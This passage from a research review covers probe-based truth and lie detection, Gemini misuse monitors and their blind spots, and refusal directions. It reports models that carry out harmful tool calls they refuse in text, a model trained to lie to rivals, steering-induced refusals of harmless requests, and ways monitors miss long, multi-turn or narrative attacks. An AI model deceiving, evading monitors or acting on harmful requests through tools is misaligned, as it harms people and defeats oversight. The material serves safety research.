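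Explicit fiction had much less effect. When the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation living inside the sun at the user's request, the scores for questions about the story barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model shifted the scores somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. False claims in the context are therefore not enough to produce a large shift. It seems to matter that the assistant asserts them as itself.

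The reversal also depended on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Scale itself could explain this, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. The researchers could not repeat the conversation tests on Qwen3 14B, which answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

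### An unsupervised probe and a steering test

The labels might have led the probe to the wrong direction, so Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. CCS searches for a direction along which the two answers to a question get consistent scores, so if "Yes" scores as true, "No" scores as false. Lampinen's team ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions in short prompts.

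CCS did worse than the supervised probe. After a conversation, its directions often classified the topic questions below chance, and many also failed on generic facts. Requiring consistency alone does little to prevent this, because a direction that labels every answer incorrectly is as consistent as one that labels every answer correctly.

All of these scores come from activations recorded after the answer is in the context, so they cannot show whether the truth direction affects which answer the model gives. To test for a causal effect, the researchers fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer will be "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context pushed Gemma towards "yes", as expected. It had the same effect in the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it pushed Gemma towards "no".

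Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another. But this experiment does not show what the reversed truth direction does, because it used a different direction at a different position. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not found the mechanism behind the reversal.

### Did the truth change, or only the role?

These results can be read in two ways. On the *changed-truth* reading, the conversation changes what the model represents as true, so the model no longer represents its earlier verdict on chakras. On the *role* reading, the direction always tracked what the model's current character would assert. In short prompts that character is a truthful assistant, so its assertions match the truth. On this reading, the model may still represent the truth as the ordinary assistant would state it, but along another direction.

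Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role, rather than changing anything like its beliefs. The rapid switching in the argument, the recovery after one critical reply and the weak effect of stories all support this. The stability of generic facts also fits, since an assistant that believes in chakras would still say that sound cannot travel through a vacuum.

The best evidence for the changed-truth reading is that the sturdier probe also reversed. Its training data included prompts on which the expected answer was false, so it was not simply predicting the next answer. But an assistant playing opposite day gives false answers it doesn't sincerely believe, whereas the assistant in the chakras conversation appears sincere. No character in the training data sincerely held a false belief, so a direction tracking the character's sincere view would have fitted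 that data perfectly. Asking the question may also change the role, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

A study published in September 2026 works out the logic of this ambiguity in a simple game. In Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials therefore cannot distinguish them, whichever label the researcher had in mind. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any fixed set of scores

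AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still decodable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The comparison was not quite even, because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies.

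The system prompt states the bit directly, so the successful probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of trial was then at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model deceived rivals less reliably in this version, and it never learned to deceive them consistently through reinforcement learning.

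Jayabahu also found that the direction a probe learns can depend on incidental details. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data differed only in the wording of the system prompt, both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Similarly, another probe might fit Lampinen's training questions equally well and not reverse in the chakras conversation.

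### Testing true and false answers under the same persona

To separate the two readings, an experiment must keep the role fixed while varying whether the answer is true. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave models 15 personas whose views contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each question, they collected a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from the persona. They placed both answers after the persona's system prompt so that a probe could not separate them by the prompt alone.

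One of the models von Klinski and colleagues tested was Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also used. On this model, an honesty direction built from opposing instructions to be honest or untruthful had an AUROC of 0.982 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.201 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe fell only from 0.945 to 0.900. They had trained it on simple facts and on questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, with labels based on what is correct. This training is very similar to the opposite-day training that had failed to prevent a reversal in the conversations.

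They also tested whether a probe tracks what a character sincerely believes. The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. On Gemma 3, a probe trained only on plain true and false statements in chat format scored 0.000, ranking every answer that matched Nora's error above every correct answer. The probe also trained on the demanded wrong answers scored 0.999. The failure was specific to Gemma 3. The plain probe scored 0.791 on Llama 3.3 70B and 1.000 on Gemma 4 31B.

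Under a persona set by a short prompt, then, the default assistant's view of the facts remains decodable in Gemma 3. This favours the role reading but does not settle what happened in the long conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, and they read the activation at the end of a complete sentence. In the chakras conversation, the assistant had spent many turns asserting false claims. Their probe also had more trouble with elaborate fictional worlds, and its AUROC for the wizard under the shared persona was only 0.693. They leave gradual drift over long conversations to future work. (Other researchers have measured such drift along an "Assistant Axis", a direction that indicates how far a model has moved from its default persona.)

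A change of role may not be enough to reverse a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. The prompted model identified itself as the character in every test, but its truth probe still placed the accepted falsehoods close to the rejected ones, with only a small shift towards true. The shift was also small when the context contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character.

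Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's turn rather than the assistant's, but they report that moving them made little difference. Their results more likely differ from Lampinen's because their biographical questions did not have the assistant argue for the disputed claims. Perhaps a reversal occurs only when the assistant repeatedly defends a claim, not when it just adopts a persona that would accept it. The story experiments also suggest this, though no one has varied persona and repeated defense separately.

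Work on more kinds of truth also suggests that a failed probe may have found the wrong direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for ordinary facts in Llama 3.3 70B transferred well to logic, ethics and fiction. The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements. A single probe trained on all these settings performed well in each.

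Context may also rotate the truth representation without destroying it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares the vector from false to true statements with and without added context, and reports changes in both angle and length that vary consistently by layer. If the vector keeps its length but turns by an angle θ, the margin of a probe aligned with the old vector is multiplied by cos θ. A turn of 60 degrees halves the margin, and a turn of 120 degrees halves it and reverses its sign. In either case, a new probe would still separate true statements from false ones.

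An experiment to settle this would use many long conversations, with the assistant coming to defend true claims in half of them and false claims in the other half, so that its role is unrelated to the truth. Researchers would train a new probe on some of these conversations, labelling each answer by what the default assistant would say, and test it on other conversations about other topics. Using new topics would ensure that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising, for example, that claims about chakras are false. An AUROC well above 0.5 would show that the model still represents the default assistant's verdict. A result near 0.5 would favour the changed-truth reading, at least for information that a linear probe can detect.

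Even if such a probe succeeded, the model might make little use of what the probe detects. When Jayabahu added the direction from the successful probe to the activations of the Gemma model trained to lie, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues likewise found that steering along their most general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while domain-specific directions improved them.

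### Why sparse autoencoders treat every position alike

Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results also affect sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually assume that an SAE feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. A related assumption is built into the training objective, as Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, demonstrate. SAE training applies the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁ at every token. In Bayesian terms, minimising a penalty amounts to assuming a prior probability that shrinks as the penalty grows. Because the penalties for T tokens add up, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

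P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

Every factor has the same form and involves only one token. The objective therefore assumes that the features active at one token are independent of those active at the next, and that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position.

Real text violates both assumptions. If a conversation is about chakras, the topic remains relevant for hundreds of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily with position, so an SAE that allows roughly the same number of features at every position may have too few for the later parts of a text.

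Their alternative, the Temporal SAE, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

h_t = D z_t(predictable) + D z_t(new)

The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so slowly changing information can persist without being penalized. On Gemma-2-2B, this version rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard SAEs. Its predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing half of the signal, versus 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the tokens of a short story, the predictable features grouped them by event, while standard SAE features mostly grouped repeated words such as "and".

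*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* describes a different method with almost the same name. It adds a training term that encourages high-level features to stay consistent along a text. This helps with a stable topic but does not guarantee that a feature keeps the same meaning. Lubana's version has a similar limit because it uses the same dictionary D at every position. A truth feature would point in the same direction at the first turn and the fortieth, even if the model's truth direction had reversed in between.

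## Misuse probes on very long inputs

A misuse probe can fail on a very long input even if the model represents the important part exactly as it would in a short one. This differs from the reversal of a truth direction, where the representation itself changes. Most misuse probes score each token and then combine the scores into one number for the whole input, and a method of combining them that works for a hundred tokens may not work for a million.

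Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and say the findings informed the probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini open to users. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations that Gemini computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every prompt, which can double the bill.

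### Short prompts in training, long prompts in the test

Kramár and colleagues deliberately kept long inputs out of both the training data and the validation data, which they used to set each probe's threshold.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, harmless but about security | Yes | No | Yes |
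| Multi-turn, harmless and attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long, harmless and attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones. No prompt appears in more than one column, and the columns also contain different kinds of text. For example, none of the ordinary prompts in the validation set involve coding, while those in the test set are all coding requests.

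The researchers made the long prompts by combining short requests with whole GitHub repositories, chosen for their relevance to the request. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Each attack is therefore a short passage in a large amount of related code, so the results may not apply to an attack spread over the whole input.

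### Four ways to combine token scores

Let hⱼ be the activation at token j of an input with n tokens. The simplest probe gives each token the score w·hⱼ and takes the average:

mean pooling: f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

The other probes first pass hⱼ through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector yⱼ. A learned vector v gives the token's score, v·yⱼ, and in two of the designs another learned vector q determines how much that score counts:

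attention pooling: f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

MultiMax: f = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

maximum of rolling means: f = maxₜ [Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ], with both sums over the 10 tokens that end at t

These formulas are for a single *head*, meaning one set of learned vectors. The probes have ten heads by default, and MultiMax adds up their maxima.

In attention pooling, the denominator of aⱼ is a sum over the whole input, so each extra token reduces the weight on the others. In the rolling version, that sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a window's score and cancels, so the score depends only on the ten tokens in the window.

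### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a probe raises an alarm when the mean token score is above 0, and a prompt contains an attack with 50 tokens that score 10, while every other token scores −1. The mean is 4.5 if the prompt has 100 tokens, but it falls to (500 − 99,950)/100,000, or about −0.99, if the prompt has 100,000 tokens, so the probe misses the attack.

Attention pooling has the same problem, but only on longer inputs. If q·yⱼ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, each of them counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary token. This keeps the score at 9.9 in the short prompt, but in the long one the 99,950 ordinary tokens still outweigh the 50 harmful ones.

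| Pooling | Attack, 100 tokens | Attack, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 100,000 tokens, one stray token scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.24 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum of rolling means (equal weights) | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a single stray token can now trigger an alarm and a longer input has more chances to contain one. If each window has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one over N windows is

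1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

Suppose a probe flags an input if any window triggers it, and each harmless window has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. The chance of wrongly flagging a harmless input is then 1% for 1,000 windows, 63% for 100,000 and over 99.9% for a million. Keeping that chance to 1% over 100,000 windows would require a false-positive rate of about one in ten million per window. Real windows overlap and neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the true chance of a false alarm would be lower, but it would still rise with input length.

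Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum makes isolated errors much less harmful, as the last row shows. This helps less if the probe also gives the stray token a high attention weight. With the same factor of 148, the window containing that token would score 9.4.

### Results on prompts of up to a million tokens

Both errors appeared in the Gemini tests. The table below also includes a probe that takes the maximum of an exponential moving average, in which each token counts half as much as the next.

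| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Maximum of moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
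| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention pooling flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. This contradicts their claim in one passage that it raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

The test error in the last column is a weighted average over nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary prompts get a weight of 50, because attacks are rare and a monitor that keeps interrupting ordinary users is useless. False alarms on harmless security questions get a weight of 2. Kramár and colleagues say missed attacks get a weight of 5, but the published test errors match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the 2.53% and 2.38% in the table would be about 4.2% and 3.9%. The two probes would still have similar errors, but a low test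 error doesn't imply a low rate of missed attacks.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of MultiMax on its own. The final design was trained only on short inputs, yet it did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long ones. Training the attention probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerator chips' memory.

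The comparison slightly favors the AlphaEvolve design because long prompts, though absent from its training data, contributed to the score AlphaEvolve used to choose between designs. The maximum of rolling means, which Kramár and colleagues designed themselves, did about as well at 2.64%. They found no statistically significant difference between the two designs, and both clearly beat mean pooling.

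### The same activations with a different score

In a standard language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If Gemini works this way, a harmful request at the very start of a prompt has the same activations whether or not a million tokens of code follow it. The mean-pooled probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks, so it must have missed most of those that began with the request. In those attacks, the request's activations would have been the same as in a short prompt, and the probe would have failed only because it averaged them with the code's.

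When a request comes after the code, the code can change the request's activations. Still, the rolling-means probe caught 97% of all the long attacks using weights learned from short prompts, so enough of the signal remained for those weights to work token by token. Comparing a request's token scores with and without the code in front of it would show how much of the signal was lost.

The first section's idea of the *same readout* needs care when a probe has two parts. Here, the token scorer transferred to long inputs, but the pooling rule and threshold did not. A researcher who saw only the 99.1% figure might have concluded that Gemini stops representing harmful intent in long contexts.

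A separate threshold for long inputs might be an easier fix than a new probe design. In the invented example, attention pooling gives −0.24 for the long attack and −0.98 for the harmless prompt, so a threshold of −0.6 would separate them. Finding such a threshold requires only harmless long prompts, as with the uniform shift in the first section. A separate threshold would do little for mean pooling, where the gap is about 0.005 and would be much smaller than the ordinary variation between prompts.

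Tests on ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem with attention pooling. It was among the best designs that Kramár and colleagues tried on 12 public classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Anyone choosing a probe based on those results could easily have picked one that misses 88% of long attacks.

### Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks

Probes with better pooling still missed many attacks. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. It also missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives, but only 2.4% of those disguised with well-known jailbreaks. The attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of the narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better as a classifier but still missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

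The probe that uses the maximum of the moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, far fewer than the other probes, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

These failures are harder to interpret than the long-context ones. The probe may have had too few examples to learn from, since its training data contained 41 multi-turn attacks. The harmful intent may also be apparent only from several messages together, so that no ten-token window contains it. Or the model may represent the request differently once it is part of a story, a possibility covered in the later section on jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, and they warn that their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

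### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Since probes are cheap and language models make fewer mistakes on some of these inputs, developers can combine them in a *cascade*. The probe reads everything. If its score is below a lower threshold the prompt passes, if it is above an upper one the system treats the prompt as an attack, and if it is in between a language model decides. When the cascade defers a fraction φ of prompts, the average cost is

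cost = cost of probe + φ × cost of language model

so deferring 2% of prompts of typical length costs about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to the language model. That is roughly the cost at which Kramár and colleagues report a lower test error for a cascade than for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Their best cascade deferred 8% of prompts according to the main text, though an appendix puts it at about 3%. The uncertainty is wide enough that the ordering of the methods could change, and they compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to flatter the best one. The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

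A cascade can outperform both the probe and the language model only if the probe is uncertain about the inputs it gets wrong. A diluted score violates this condition. If the lower threshold is −0.5, the cascade passes an attack that scores −0.99 without sending it to the language model. Pooling therefore has to work on long inputs before a cascade can help with them.

At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested linear probes, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that the probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and that they worked well as the first stage of a cascade. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers from January, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that begin with a probe.

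### When averaging beats the maximum

The best pooling rule also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on data generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people.

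In these tests, mean pooling, attention pooling and a variant that weights each token by its own score did best. Taking the maximum, with or without rolling means, was generally worse and came close only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it, while a maximum reflects only its few most alarming words. For example, "This could kill us" may indicate high stakes on a building site but not in a joke about a spicy dinner.

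Their result does not contradict the Gemini study, because a request for malware hidden in a million tokens of code occupies a small part of the text, while the stakes of a short conversation are spread across it. McKenzie's team did not set out to test extreme lengths, where mean pooling would face the dilution described above. Neither rule is obviously right for a property spread across a very long input.

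McKenzie and colleagues' results also show why a high AUROC is not enough for a monitor. Their attention probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But at a 1% false positive rate on the test datasets, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. They recommend probes as a first filter, where a false positive uses some computation but does not interrupt a user. Adding as few as 32 examples from the probe's intended setting noticeably improved its performance.

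### Probes trained on long sessions

By late 2026, developers were training probes directly on long sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They used more than a million labelled passages from sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. The probe carries a small memory from one token to the next, so earlier messages can affect each score without the probe averaging over all of them.

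Alfano and colleagues also compare published designs from other laboratories. Anthropic's design smooths linear scores over recent tokens, OpenAI's uses attention with a decay, and Google's takes the maximum over windows. None relies on a plain average of the whole input.

The Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out sessions, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. Alfano and colleagues set both thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger an alarm. Setting thresholds by whole sessions accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long session, provided that the validation sessions are about as long as the real ones. It puts less of a limit on false alarms within a session, and the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The probe still did better when the researchers compared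 the two over a range of low false-alarm rates.

Probe design mattered much less here than in the Gemini study, at least for detecting whether a session contained any harm. On AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, the probe with a memory scored 0.950, a probe that scores each token separately 0.939, and an attention probe 0.930. This fits the Gemini result that an attention probe handles long inputs well once trained on them. The designs differed more in finding *where* the harm was, with scores of 0.884, 0.835 and 0.786.

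Every method still became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, although only 29 sessions reached 128,000 tokens, and later passages may also be harder for other reasons. The Beam probe raised an alarm in just 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate dataset, some of which were over a million tokens long.

The source of the text affected false alarms more. With the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of the harmless sessions that Reflection AI had generated for training and testing, 6.9% of those from real deployment, and about 19% of a small set from the security company Gray Swan. Under a stricter threshold, it detected 92% of the harmful generated sessions but 73% of the harmful deployment sessions. The probe, which was trained on long sessions, also did worse on short prompts. It caught 79% of isolated harmful requests from a public benchmark, compared with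 95% of the harmful requests within its own test sessions.

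## Refusal when a chat model is given tools

Besides checking a model's input with a separate misuse probe, developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In chat, the model refuses by writing text. A model with tools can also issue commands that send emails or move money, so to refuse, it must also not issue the harmful command. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether refusal works the same way in chat and with tools. Both build on the *refusal direction*, a 2024 finding about chat models.

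### One direction in chat

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. At every layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate refusal direction.

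From the candidates, they chose the direction whose ablation reduced refusal most on a validation set, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one near the end might just represent the word "I", which begins many refusals.

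Ablating this one direction at every layer and token made the models comply with most of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The first section defined the refusal direction by contrasting prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers. Arditi and colleagues instead contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. This makes little difference in chat, because these models refuse nearly every harmful request, and the team discarded harmful validation prompts that a model did not refuse. But as they acknowledge, the direction could represent harm rather than refusal. This matters when a model recognises that a request is harmful and complies anyway.

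Even within chat, the effect of ablation could depend on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Arditi and colleagues built the ablation permanently into the weights and tested the edited models on a standard set of harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default one. Over 12 system prompts, its compliance averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The edited Qwen 7B averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of only 6 points.

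### More dimensions and more languages

Later work found that the single direction is one of many. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for *cones*, sets of directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

in which every member controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Ablating one direction may therefore leave others that can still produce a refusal.

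Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and only the style of refusal varied.

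Ablation separated the directions better than steering did. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Successfully steering a model with a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction, because steering works with many directions.

Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal in separate directions. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it (discussed in the later section on jailbreaks).

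The refusal direction transfers across languages, at least among those in which the model reliably refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction computed from the English prompts sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in all of them. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also typically raised compliance, to around 90% or more. Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages in which the models did not reliably refuse, as they complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any intervention.

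Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages. The English direction transferred well to Belarusian, where ablating it raised compliance from about 25% to 99%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with around 90% of harmful requests before any ablation, and directions computed from those languages had little effect in any language. Ablating the Bashkir direction, for example, raised English compliance only from 5% to 6%. This is probably because a difference in means can capture refusal only if the model refuses some of the prompts. Giving a model tools also reduces refusal, so it creates a similar difficulty.

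### From plain chat to a tool call in five steps

Behavioural tests had already shown that a model that refuses a request in text may still act on it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six frontier models attempted forbidden tool calls for requests they refused in text, even when the system prompt stressed safety. Shasha Yu and colleagues, as summarised in *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), reported that adding tools increased policy violations under identical prompts.

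Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, divided the change from chat to tool use into steps. They used requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that come with the functions needed to carry them out. One request asks the model to book a hotel and tell clients where to collect their drugs. The text of the request stayed the same in five conditions:

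- *Plain chat*: the model has no tools and must answer in prose.
- *Agent wording*: the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools, but there are no tools.
- *Tools visible, neutral prompt*: the model sees the relevant functions and seven generic tools but must still answer in prose. The system prompt does not urge it to call them.
- *Tools visible, urging prompt*: the same, except that the system prompt is the one from the agent-wording condition.
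- *Told to act*: the model has the tools, the urging prompt and an explicit instruction to use them.

| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Plain chat | Agent wording | Tools visible, neutral | Tools visible, urging | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 54% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 74% | 54% |
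| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 83% | 79% |

Agent wording alone had little effect in six models and raised refusal by about eight percentage points in the other two, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Making tools visible reduced refusal in all eight, even though the user's message still asked for prose. With the urging prompt, visible tools accounted for between 35% (Qwen3-32B) and 88% (Llama-3.1-70B) of the total drop in refusal from plain chat. Refusal in chat was also a poor predictor of refusal with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 10% of the time and the other 78%.

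The scoring method changes between the second and third columns of rates, where refusal also first falls in every model. Without tools, another language model judges whether the reply is a refusal. With tools, a model counts as complying if it calls one of the functions that the harmful task requires. This change probably understates the drop in refusal, since a model that explained in prose how to commit the crime would not count as complying.

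A more serious problem with the Llama results is that a model without tools may decline a request, such as sending an email, because it can't carry it out. Rodríguez and colleagues don't count a reply as a refusal if it mentions only missing tools, but they do count refusals that give no reason. In plain chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 65% of harmful requests without giving a reason and cited harm in only 29%. It also refused 21% of benign requests without explanation. Some of the refusals in its 94% total for harmful requests may therefore be due to missing tools rather than the harm involved. In a separate test that let models work over several turns, it also ended up refusing 32% of harmful tasks, against 7.5% in the comparable single-turn test.

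Qwen3-8B provides firmer evidence because it cited harm in 96% of its plain-chat replies, and its refusal rate still fell from 97% to 54% when it was given tools. A smaller test used 250 requests to disclose someone's private information and kept the system prompt the same with and without tools. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 0%, and Gemma-4-12B's fell from 56% to 48%. The change for gpt-oss-20b was not statistically significant.

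### Harm stays decodable, but the model refuses less

A model might comply with harmful requests more often when given tools because it no longer represents them as harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed two *harm directions*, one for plain chat and one for the condition where they told the model to act. Each is the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests at the last token before the reply. They then tested both directions on both kinds of prompt, using only requests they had not used to compute the directions.

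| Model | Chat direction on chat (AUROC) | Chat direction on tool prompts | Tool direction on tool prompts | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 |

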